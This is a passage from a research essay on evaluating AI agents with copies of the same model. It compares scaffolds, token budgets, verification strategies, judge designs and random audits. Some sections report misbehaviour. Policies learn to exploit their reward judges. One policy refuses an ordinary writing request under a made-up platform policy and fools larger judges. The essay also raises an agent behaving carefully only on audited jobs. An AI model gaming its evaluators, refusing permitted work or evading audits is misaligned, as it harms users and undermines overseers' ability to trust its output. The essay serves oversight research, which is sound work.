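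Adding tasks would barely improve the ranking of models, because the terms divided by n shrink toward zero as n grows, but σ²_MA stays the same. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, already had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994. Readers can usually trust a result showing that one agent beats another, but they can't safely conclude from it that the first agent has better weights. The parity argument relies on a similar inference when it treats the policy's success as evidence of what a copy of its weights can do elsewhere.

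### What leaderboards cannot show

Differences in SWE-bench scores between scaffolds running the same model can reflect developers' skill and effort as well as scaffold design, because scaffolds were not assigned to models at random. One team might spend months tuning a scaffold built around the model and publish only its best result, while another might spend a week trying the model in a scaffold built for something else. Developers can also improve a scaffold by looking at failures on the benchmark itself, in which case some of its advantage may disappear on other tasks.

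The records make it hard to correct for this. Fewer than half of the submissions that Liu and colleagues studied named a single model in usable form, and these covered only 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations of 30 models and 34 scaffolds. HAL is more systematic, but it also lacks results for many combinations and usually has only one run for each of the others. Gundlach and colleagues also cannot tell which part of a scaffold makes the difference. If a scaffold has both a better search tool and a longer list of instructions, either could explain its lead.

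### Experiments on GAIA and tau-bench

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares five models in three scaffolds. Starace published the hypotheses and design before collecting the data. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the middle level, with three attempts at each question.

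In the first scaffold, called ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor that carries out the steps, and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The same model fills every role.

The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% of the middle-level questions correctly with the planner, actor and rater, and 56% with ReAct. These figures exclude runs that failed because of connection errors with Anthropic's servers, which mostly affected the two scaffolds with planners. If those runs are counted as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points.

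The tools also differed. ReAct used a web browser, while the other two scaffolds used a web search tool and had a text editor. The 28-point gap therefore reflects both the tools and how the scaffold organizes the work. For Opus, the two scaffolds with planners performed almost equally well in Starace's statistical model, so the tools plausibly account for much of the gap.

Those two scaffolds had identical tools, but the choice between them still clearly affected other models' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 86.0% on the middle level when it wrote its plan first, but 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater. On the easy level, planning first was by far the worst scaffold for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, which answered only 22.6% of the questions correctly. Gemini answered 84.3% of the same questions correctly with that scaffold.

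Averaged over the models, ReAct made 22 tool calls per question on the middle level, while the scaffold that planned first made about six. When a tool call failed during an attempt, 38% of attempts with ReAct still ended in a correct answer, compared with 57% of those with the planner, actor and rater. Starace could not determine why. The rater may detect the error and send the work back.

Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning in every run to limit costs. This keeps the comparison fair, but a model that reasons at length before each action may have less need for a separate planner.

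A second experiment shows how easily a small sample produces a large gap. In tau-bench, an agent serves customers played by another model and is scored on whether the company's database ends up in the right state. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the benchmark's four built-in scaffolds. One model's success rate changed by 26.7 percentage points between scaffolds. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another.

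Each of these success rates came from 15 tasks, so 26.7 points is a difference of four tasks. A model that solves half of all tasks in every scaffold would by chance show a gap of about 27 points between the best and worst of four 15-task samples. The chance gap would be smaller if the same tasks were hard in every scaffold, but Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences. Their result is compatible with either a large scaffold effect or none.

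### Models in their makers' own scaffolds

Some developers make both a model and a scaffold for it. Anthropic makes Claude Code and OpenAI makes Codex CLI, both for programming, and each also publishes a toolkit for building other agents. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that such a company can train its model by reinforcement learning inside its own scaffold while adjusting the scaffold to the model. The weights could then adapt to the scaffold's tool names, the format it requires for edits, and the point at which it shortens a long context. A different scaffold that offers the same functions in another form would then perform worse with the same weights.

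*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's toolkits with its own scaffold on ten long scenarios, such as building a game step by step. Scores are the percentage of the grading criteria that the results met.

| Model | Li and colleagues' scaffold | Anthropic's toolkit | OpenAI's toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
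| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude 4.5 Opus gained 20.5 points in the toolkit from its own developer, Anthropic. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's, which could easily be chance with ten scenarios. MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 also did best in Anthropic's toolkit, although Anthropic made neither. Li and colleagues suggest that the two models' developers may have trained them for it, but a toolkit that suits several models would produce the same result. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same in every toolkit.

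The evidence from CORE-Bench is also mixed. In this benchmark, an agent receives a paper's code and data, has to get the code to run, and answers questions about the results. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected errors in the benchmark and ran three models in three scaffolds each on the resulting 39 tasks. OpenCode and CORE-Agent are open-source scaffolds, and the benchmark's creators built CORE-Agent for it.

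| Model | Its maker's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |

A model does not always do best in its maker's scaffold. GPT-5.4 solved almost twice as many tasks in OpenAI's Codex CLI as in CORE-Agent, with the same reasoning setting and a shorter time limit. But Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent and fewer in Anthropic's Claude Code.

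A scaffold can handicap one model and not another. On one task in CORE-Agent, the links to the paper's data pointed to a folder from a different run. Opus 4.6 noticed this, deleted the links and created correct ones. GPT-5.4 found an empty data folder, searched the web for the paper's published results, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. On the same task in Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 ran the code, found out why it crashed, and changed one setting to fix the crash.

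A model's performance can differ even between versions of the same scaffold. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with version 0.122 of Codex CLI than with version 0.130. With the later version, it produced a quarter as much text and ran two thirds as many commands. A routine software update could therefore change an evaluator's measured performance while its weights and instructions stay the same.

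If developers do train models inside their scaffolds, the parity argument is weaker, because the policy would run in the setup it was trained in, while an evaluator copy given a simple review prompt would not. None of these studies provides direct evidence, which would require training two copies of one model in different scaffolds and testing each copy in both.

### The same score with different failures

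Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% (32 of 39 tasks) in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks (31%). Because the scores are equal, the model must have solved six of those tasks only in OpenCode and the other six only in CORE-Agent. It solved 26 tasks in both scaffolds and failed one in both.

This result matters more for the parity argument than the large gaps do. A company that sees a 28-point gap knows that its evaluator is weaker than its policy, but if both score 82.1%, it might conclude that they are equally able. That is true on average, but their results differed on 12 of the tasks. The two scaffolds shared one failure, close to the 1.3 expected if their failures were independent, so knowing where the model failed in one scaffold did not help predict where it would fail in the other.

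In one of these tasks, an R package refused to load in CORE-Agent, and the model replaced the paper's analysis with a simplified one that gave a wrong value. In OpenCode, the same model resolved the version conflicts one by one, repaired the old code and ran the complete analysis. On another task, the model did better in CORE-Agent, where it made a copy of the script without the missing packages and ran only what it needed. In OpenCode, it installed a package but ran out of time while processing the data.

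Some of the 12 disagreements could be due to chance. A model run twice in the same scaffold will also solve somewhat different tasks, and Nadgir and colleagues repeated runs only in Codex CLI, so it's unclear how many disagreements repeating a run in one scaffold would have produced. Opus 4.5 also ran with different settings. It used extended reasoning in OpenCode but not in CORE-Agent, and had 45 minutes per task in OpenCode but five hours in CORE-Agent.

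The types of failure, however, differed in ways that are hard to attribute to chance. Across all three models, more than half of the failures in CORE-Agent came from calculating or reporting the wrong quantity. None of the failures in OpenCode did, and most of them were timeouts and missing software. The models' methods also differed between scaffolds. Opus 4.5 read its answer off a picture of a graph in 3% of its runs in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent. When an agent used this as a fallback after abandoning the original code, it was right only about half the time.

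Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern across the nine HAL benchmarks. They could not determine whether models or scaffolds contribute more to overall scores, but they estimated an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models in which tasks they help to solve.

An evaluator can catch more of a policy's errors if the two fail on different tasks. Suppose the policy runs Opus 4.5 in OpenCode and the evaluator repeats each task with the same model in CORE-Agent. The policy gets seven tasks wrong, and the evaluator gets six of those right. An evaluator in the policy's own scaffold might have failed on more of them. But the evaluator also gets six other tasks wrong that the policy got right. A human who sees only that the answers differ would have to investigate 12 tasks to find six of the policy's errors, and would miss the seventh if both systems gave the same wrong answer.

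Two systems with equal scores don't always differ this much. The top two submissions on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 of 500 problems, and their results differed on only 36. If their failures had been unrelated, their results would have differed on about 165. Liu and colleagues found that leading agents on this benchmark mostly solve the same problems, and that the stronger agent solves most of the problems the weaker one does. A company can find out which pattern it has by comparing its two systems task by task, but not by comparing their overall scores.

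### Do rankings survive a change of scaffold?

Which model is better may matter more than the exact scores. If the best model in one scaffold is usually the best in others, a company that builds its evaluator from its strongest model is making a sensible choice. Gundlach and colleagues found that most pairs of scaffolds preserved rankings moderately well. The order hardly changed on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, but on GAIA two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

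Claims that rankings are stable sometimes refer to stability across subsets of tasks rather than across scaffolds. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tried to predict how agents would rank on a full benchmark from their results on a fraction of its tasks. The best method put 90% of pairs in the right order, even for agents whose scaffold had not been used to choose those tasks. Predictions of exact scores were much worse. Because each agent kept its scaffold throughout, the study shows that a few tasks can stand in for many, but it does not show whether models keep their order when they switch scaffolds.

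The results for CORE-Bench Hard seem to conflict. Hardy and colleagues found the strongest agreement between scaffolds on this benchmark, while Gundlach and colleagues found that models that did better in CORE-Agent tended to do worse in Claude Code. This is probably because Gundlach and colleagues compared only a few Claude models of similar strength, whose order can easily reverse, while Hardy and colleagues compared 34 models from several developers. Large differences between models may well persist across scaffolds even when small ones don't.

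Even stable rankings of models across scaffolds give the parity argument little support. The evaluator and the policy have the same weights, so the argument depends on how much worse those weights perform in the evaluator's scaffold than in the policy's. A model can score 20 points lower in the evaluator's scaffold and still rank first in both.

### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

Gundlach and colleagues think scaffolds will probably remain as important as they are now, or become more so. They also mention the possibility that scaffolds will matter less with each generation, because a capable model might plan its own work, recover from errors and write a missing tool when it needs one. The gap between a policy and its evaluator copy would then shrink even if nobody worked to close it.

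Zhang and colleagues found some support for the expectation in a data-processing test. The agent must fetch records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit a clean table. In the original scaffold, software did nearly all of this, and seven models submitted identical tables. The researchers then had the models do this work themselves. On one task with five runs per model, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still got everything right. GPT-4o fell to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to zero.

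So the stronger models did not need the software, at least for this simple job. On a wider set of five tasks, Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.974, while GPT-5 averaged 0.930 but failed completely in at least one run. In the original scaffold, the models had all scored the same, which again hid the differences in their abilities.

The results on GAIA depended on how hard the questions were. Starace had predicted that stronger models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds. The gaps below are in percentage points and exclude the runs with connection errors.

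| Model, from weakest to strongest | Easy questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

On the easy questions, the gap shrank as predicted. On the harder ones, the strongest of the three models had the largest gap. Models from other developers didn't fit a simple rule either. On the harder questions, the gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 6 for GPT-5.5.

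Comparisons between successive models also give mixed results. On SWE-bench, the gap between scaffolds fell from 29.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 19.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet, with a similar number of scaffolds. On CORE-Bench, it rose from 8 points for Opus 4.5 to 18 for Opus 4.6, though the shorter time limit in OpenCode may explain part of the increase.

These results are consistent with a limited version of the expectation, that a model no longer needs a good scaffold for tasks that have become easy for it. But companies will keep giving new models harder work. The database migration takes the current agent nine hours, and if the next model can do it in a single call, the company will probably give that model a bigger job. The evaluator then has to check work at the limit of what the weights can do, where the scaffold still seems to matter.

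### An evaluator in a different scaffold

All of these experiments compared scaffolds that let the model use tools over several steps. The database company's evaluator has one call and no tools, so its setup differs from the agent's more than most of the setups in these studies differ from each other. Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the scaffolds in their data would look far better against a baseline that couldn't call tools. If the company asked the evaluator to do the migration itself, it would probably score below the agent by more than the 10 to 30 points common in these comparisons.

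These studies measured how well agents produce work, but the company asks the evaluator to judge the migration. In the earlier notation, the studies estimate how C(w, z, D_work) changes with z, whereas the parity argument requires an estimate of how C(w, z, D_check) changes with z. The scaffold's effect could be smaller for judging. An evaluator that only has to notice a wrong currency conversion in the code doesn't need a scaffold that retries failed downloads. The effect could also be just as large. For instance, if the flaw appears only when someone runs the new system, the evaluator has to install the same software and get past the same errors as the agent did.

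CORE-Bench comes closest to evaluation, since rerunning a paper's code is one way to check its results. But its creators selected papers whose code they knew would reproduce the results, so an agent can score 100% without having to recognize that a result is wrong.

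## Experiments that vary inference compute

After choosing a scaffold, a company still has to decide how many tokens its agent may use for a job and how many its evaluator may use to check the work. The database company gives its agent nine hours and 12 copies, and its evaluator a single call. Researchers have tested many amounts of inference compute for agents that produce work, but fewer for models that judge that work.

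### Scores at larger token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that recent agents keep solving more hacking tasks as their token budgets grow well beyond what evaluators usually allow. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, every doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. A run with the larger budget cost $10 on average and always less than $60.

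*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect in other fields, with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, agents could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the context filled up, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary (compaction). Scores on research mathematics, command-line tasks and difficult expert questions kept rising beyond the usual budgets, while scores on medical conversations leveled off early. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small budget can understate the difference between two generations.

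AISI has also expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase in budget raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. A policy and its evaluator copy could therefore differ this much if they had the same weights but different token budgets.

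Some of this increase is less impressive than it looks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two effects that are combined in such numbers. A longer task takes more tokens even if the agent makes no mistakes, and extra tokens can also let an agent solve a task it would otherwise fail. For tasks that are easy to check, the post considers it plausible that eight times the compute doubles the time horizon. At that rate, a budget 20 times as large would multiply the horizon by 2.7, but the horizon of AISI's model grew sixfold. The smaller budget had probably just cut off many of the longer tasks. AISI combined its own data with data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and found that agents used thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour.

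An evaluator would run into the same limit. Reading the record of a nine-hour job takes a certain number of tokens however good the evaluator is, so an evaluator with a fixed token budget would fail first on the longest jobs.

### Finding a right answer and recognizing it

Many of the gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured came with help from a perfect evaluator. In half of their main experiment, the scaffold told the agent after each submission whether it was right, and the agent could submit up to 999 times. In the other half, the agent received only a neutral acknowledgement. Repeated submission improved results on every benchmark. Correct feedback mattered most on the expert questions and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, where it could guide the search for a better answer. A hacker's agent gets such feedback from the task itself, because it can see whether a stolen password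 works. The database company has no comparable feedback, so it wants an evaluator.

In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, February 2026), agents worked without this help and often gained nothing from more compute. They had a large shared set of tools and were given tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Whenever an agent tried to stop early, the scaffold prompted it to continue until its context reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first, then leveled off or fell, and in some cases it fell from the start. On search tasks, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved measurably up to 112,000 tokens of context, but not between 112,000 and 128,000. Agents got some questions right with a short budget and wrong with a longer one. Part of this is chance, because the agent started from scratch at every budget, but Li, Ming and colleagues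 also think that a long history interferes with the agent's reasoning.

The conflict with AISI's results arises partly because AISI allowed millions of tokens and tested newer models. AISI also counted a task as solved from the first success onward, so its curves can't go down, but the agents in the February study could replace a right answer with a wrong one. An agent that gets no reliable signal to stop can do the same.

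Li, Ming and colleagues also had agents make several independent attempts. With four attempts instead of one, the share of tasks with at least one right answer grew by about half. But the agents often failed to pick out the right attempt, and some chose worse when they had more to choose from. GPT-5, as an outside judge, generally scored lower than the models that judged their own work. These scores cover only right answers, so a model that approved everything would get a perfect score. GPT-5 lost points by rejecting some right answers, and the study didn't measure how many wrong ones either judge would have accepted. Its result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that models gain least from checking themselves.

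In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) separately calculated the chance that at least one candidate is right and the chance of submitting a right one if there is one. The success rate is the product of the two. Five low-cost models each wrote three programs for each of 100 contest problems, then read their own three programs and picked one. This gave 376 correct submissions out of 500. Picking the program that passed the most public example tests instead gave 453 from the same candidates, at 12 to 49% lower cost.

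Most of that gap comes from cases in which the judge returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases would have saved 61 submissions. Bad judgment explains the remaining difference of 16 between the judge's choices and the tests. On mathematics problems, the judge with this fallback got 186 of 292 right. A majority vote among the same answers got 182 right, so the additional model call added four correct answers.

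### Long sessions and fresh starts

A developer can put a large budget into one long session or into several independent ones. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared the two on tasks with a numerical score, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster. Suppose one side makes n attempts at such a task and the other makes m attempts of the same kind. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with odds of n to m. On the Elo scale this is a lead of

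400 · log₁₀(n/m)

points. Ten times as many independent attempts therefore always add 400 points, which means a 91% chance of winning.

Four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, worked on 14 problems with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing a session was better than starting over. After the first few context compactions, they gained no more than independent attempts would have, and at the largest budgets they gained less, possibly because an agent commits to an approach early and refines it without reconsidering. If so, an evaluator that starts with an empty context has an advantage over the agent it evaluates, even with the same weights.

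Top human contestants in programming contests of 10 to 14 days showed the opposite pattern, as each doubling of their time brought a larger gain than the one before. The researchers chose these contestants by final rank, which favors people who kept improving, so the contrast with agents may be somewhat exaggerated.

Developers can use the point where an agent's progress slows to decide how to divide a token budget. On a packing task, the coding agent Kimi Code fell behind independent attempts after about 38 million tokens, which suggested dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions. The best result of the three was 264 Elo points ahead of one long session and 355 ahead of ten short ones, equivalent to winning 82% and 89% of comparisons. The task came with a scoring program, so choosing the best result took no judgment. If the task were a database migration with no such program, someone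 would have to work out which of the three results was best.

Parallel copies can also divide the work instead of repeating it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that gives parts of a research question to sub-agents, which search at the same time. On Anthropic's internal test, this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. The lead agent and the single agent both ran Claude Opus 4. The sub-agents ran Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model, so the multi-agent system had weaker weights on average. One question asked for all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched sequentially and failed to find the answer. As an evaluator, it could have checked individual names but probably couldn't have told whether the list was complete.

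Anthropic attributes the 90.2% gain mainly to using enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The gain therefore doesn't show that several agents do better than one agent using the same number of tokens.

### A policy that tries until its check passes

An agent with a large budget can keep trying until an attempt passes its own check, and this changes what an evaluator receives. Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 1% chance of being right, and the agent's check passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The probability that an attempt passes is

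0.01 · 0.9 + 0.99 · 0.05 = 0.0585

so the agent needs about 17 attempts on average. It submits the first one that passes. The chance that this answer is right is 0.009/0.0585, or about 15%.

If the evaluator repeats the identical check, it approves every submission, and 85% of them are wrong. It would have looked good in advance because its verdict is correct on 95% of ordinary attempts. It does worse on the submissions because the agent has already used the same check to filter out nearly all the wrong answers that the evaluator could have caught.

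A second, independent check with the same error rates as the first raises the probability that an answer that passes is right from 15% to 77%. Before any check, the odds that an attempt is right are 1 to 99. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18, so they are 18 to 99 after one pass and 324 to 99 after two. The evaluator making the second check accepts only 18% of the answers that pass the first. If the agent starts again after each rejection by either check, it takes about 95 attempts on average to get an answer accepted.

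The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that the agent can make as many as it needs, and that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. It also assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent of those made by the agent's check. Two copies of a model rarely meet this condition, since many of their errors come from the same weights. To allow for this, suppose that with probability c the evaluator reaches the same verdict as the agent's check, and otherwise judges independently. Then c is the correlation between the two verdicts, both among right answers and among wrong ones.

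| Correlation c | Submissions the evaluator accepts | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 15% |

A correlation of 0.1 removes more than a third of the benefit. Giving the evaluator more inference compute only partly helps, because repeating the check and taking a majority vote reduces its random errors but not the shared ones.

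Task difficulty also matters. If each attempt had a 50% chance of being right, the first to pass the agent's check would be right 95% of the time, so it would hardly matter that the evaluator adds nothing. An evaluator copy is therefore least useful on tasks so hard that the agent needs many attempts.

Many agents make several attempts and submit the one their check scores highest, instead of stopping at the first one that passes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) analyzes this policy. If score and true quality are both normally distributed with correlation ρ, the policy gets only ρ times the improvement that a perfect check would give with the same number of attempts. With ρ = 0.5, it needs more than 500 attempts to match what a perfect check achieves with 10.

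Results can be worse than this model predicts. In one experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar selected among very short programs using a learned check that scored them by superficial features. The quality of the selected program peaked at about 512 candidates, then fell to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 at 2,048 candidates. Selecting by running the programs reached 0.83. The programs were tiny and the check was deliberately crude, but in a test with language models as judges, selection among honest answers alone also produced large gaps between score and result. Instructing a model to fool the judge did not work. An evaluator may therefore receive misleading work even without any intent to deceive.

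A flawed check can also misdirect a search while the model is still writing an answer. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how a search that always continues the highest-scoring lines of reasoning can be left only with lines that contain an error the check misses, so a wider search may lower accuracy. Their method accepts each step with a probability that rises with its score, then takes a majority vote among the finished answers.

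### Dividing a budget between solving and checking

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked how a model should divide a fixed budget between writing solutions and checking them. The same model did both jobs, in most experiments with extra training for checking, so the checker was an evaluator copy. If the model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, the cost is

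C = S · (1 + λV)

With λ = 2 and 32 checks, each solution takes 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one. With about the compute needed for four checked solutions, the model could write 260 unchecked ones and take a majority vote.

Voting was the better choice for most practical compute budgets. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics, checking needed eight times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and checking was worthwhile only at larger budgets. Checking helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30%. Where checking was worthwhile, the best number of solutions grew about three- to fourfold each time the number of checks per solution doubled.

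Voting requires answers that can match, such as numbers. Two sound database migrations will rarely have identical code, so the company can't replace its evaluator with a vote. The comparison still shows that a copy can use far more tokens to check an answer than it takes to produce one, even when the answer is one line long.

A model can also check its work by revising it, which risks making it worse. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. As Yang and colleagues write it, the change in accuracy is

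(1 − p) · r − p · d

If revision corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers but makes 5% of its right answers wrong, it raises accuracy for a model that starts below 80% and lowers it for one that starts above. In experiments, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's accuracy on mathematics rose from 77% to 80% when it could revise its answers. Its success rate on tasks with office apps and similar software fell from 49% to 34% when it reviewed its progress after every two steps.

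### Judges that reason before they score

Judges can also use more inference compute for each verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give only a score. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard for a good answer. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, used those judges to provide the rewards for training policies, and then graded the policies with gpt-oss-120b.

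Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge learned to exploit it. The policy's scores from that judge rose toward the maximum, while its scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. This happened even with a 14-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. Yet on a fixed set of answers, the 14-billion-parameter judge agreed slightly better with gpt-oss-120b than the reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well it resists exploitation by a policy trained against it.

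The policy that learned from the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was better only according to gpt-oss-120b. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, made up a platform policy that forbids such texts, and added a note praising its refusal. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs that the researchers read. Gpt-oss-120b still gave it high scores after its instructions were rewritten to warn about the strategy. GPT-4.1 was also fooled, preferring this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policy had only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the judges it fooled.

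The reasoning judges had also trained on the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, so extra compute was not their only advantage. Policies exploited reasoning judges that lacked this training, just as they exploited non-reasoning judges. Still, the amount of reasoning seems to matter. Judges of 8 billion parameters that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict reached agreements of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, and longer reasoning also led to policies that gpt-oss-120b scored higher. The experiment suggests that a small judge can use inference compute to reproduce a large judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

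Thinking longer can substitute for better weights, but it takes much more inference compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model needs about 25 times the inference compute to match one trained with ten times as much compute. Larger models also gain more per token on harder and longer tasks, so a small evaluator would need the most extra compute on the work that is hardest to check.

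### The cost of checking and random audits

In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the reasoning judges used as many machines as training the policy did. Paul Christiano proposed a rule in the exchange about informed oversight: if an evaluator uses ten times as much compute as the policy, it has to run less than a tenth as often. If the evaluator uses k times as much compute per job as the policy and checks a fraction f of the jobs, the total compute is 1 + k · f times that of the policy alone. Christiano's rule keeps k · f below 1, so the total is less than twice the compute of the policy alone.

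Christiano was talking about training, where checking a fraction of the work can be enough because feedback on a few jobs changes the weights, which affects how the policy does all later jobs. After deployment, an audit catches flaws only in the jobs it covers. In the invented database company example, 20 of 100 migrations are flawed, and an evaluator with the agent's full setup finds 90% of flaws. If it audits ten migrations picked at random, an average of two will be flawed and it will catch 1.8. The single-call evaluator finds only 20% of flaws but checks all 100 migrations, so it catches 4 and costs far less.

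Audits are much better for measuring how often something goes wrong. If the evaluator is reliable, 300 random audits that find no flaw suggest a flaw rate below 1%, however many jobs the agent does. AISI paid an average of $10 for a run with up to 50 million tokens, and at that price 300 audits would cost about $3,000. The company could run a cheap check on every job and use random audits to find out how much that check misses.

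A flaw rate below 1% can still mean nearly 30 flawed migrations among 3,000, and one might be enough to corrupt a customer's payment records. Audits also find a repeated flaw slowly. If the company audits a tenth of all jobs and its evaluator finds 90% of flaws, it takes 25 flawed jobs to reach a 90% chance of catching one. If the agent can tell which jobs the company will audit, it could be careful only on those.

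The measured rate also depends on how accurate the evaluator is. The agent that tried until its check passed got 85% of its submissions wrong, but an auditor using the same check would report no flaws. Auditing more jobs would not correct this error, and it would make the company more confident in the wrong rate.

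## Experiments that vary the evaluator's tools, memory and access

An evaluator without access to a database can't observe what a program does to it, however many tokens the evaluator may use. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike asks whether evaluating code is easier than writing it when the evaluator isn't allowed to run it. Such a ban can be justified if the code might contain a Trojan or break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for untrusted software), because someone has to review that code carefully before anybody runs it. Leike thinks rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

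Leike refers to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can read an arbitrary program and decide whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Particular programs can still be easy to judge. Running the code doesn't remove this limit, because a run shows only what the program does with one input. But one run on realistic data may reveal ordinary mistakes that would take hours to find by reading.

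### Fixed evidence and gathered evidence

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, formally define two kinds of AI judge. One reads a fixed packet and returns a verdict:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the work under evaluation and C is whatever else someone supplied, such as criteria, a reference answer or part of a log. The judge may reason at length, but it can't add anything to x or C. An agentic judge gathers evidence in steps:

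a_t ~ π(· | s_t), o_t = Ω(a_t), s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t), ŷ = g(s_T)

The state s_t holds everything the judge has collected by step t, starting with x and any initial context. The judge's rule π picks the next check a_t, such as opening a file or running a test. Ω returns the observation o_t, and u adds it to the state. After T steps, g turns the state into a verdict. A judge that runs a predetermined list of tests also counts as agentic, but one that only asks a single model for five overall scores and averages them does not.

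If a flawed job and a sound one leave the same x and C, a fixed-packet judge will flag both equally often. Suppose that 40% of flawed migrations have a perfectly good code change, because the agent did the damage some other way, for instance by deleting refund records while exploring. If the judge flags a share r of the visible flaws and a share f of sound migrations, it flags

0.6 · r + 0.4 · f

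of the flawed ones. A perfect reader, with r = 1 and f = 0, reaches 60%. Better weights or longer reasoning can't raise this figure, and the judge can exceed it only by also flagging sound migrations.

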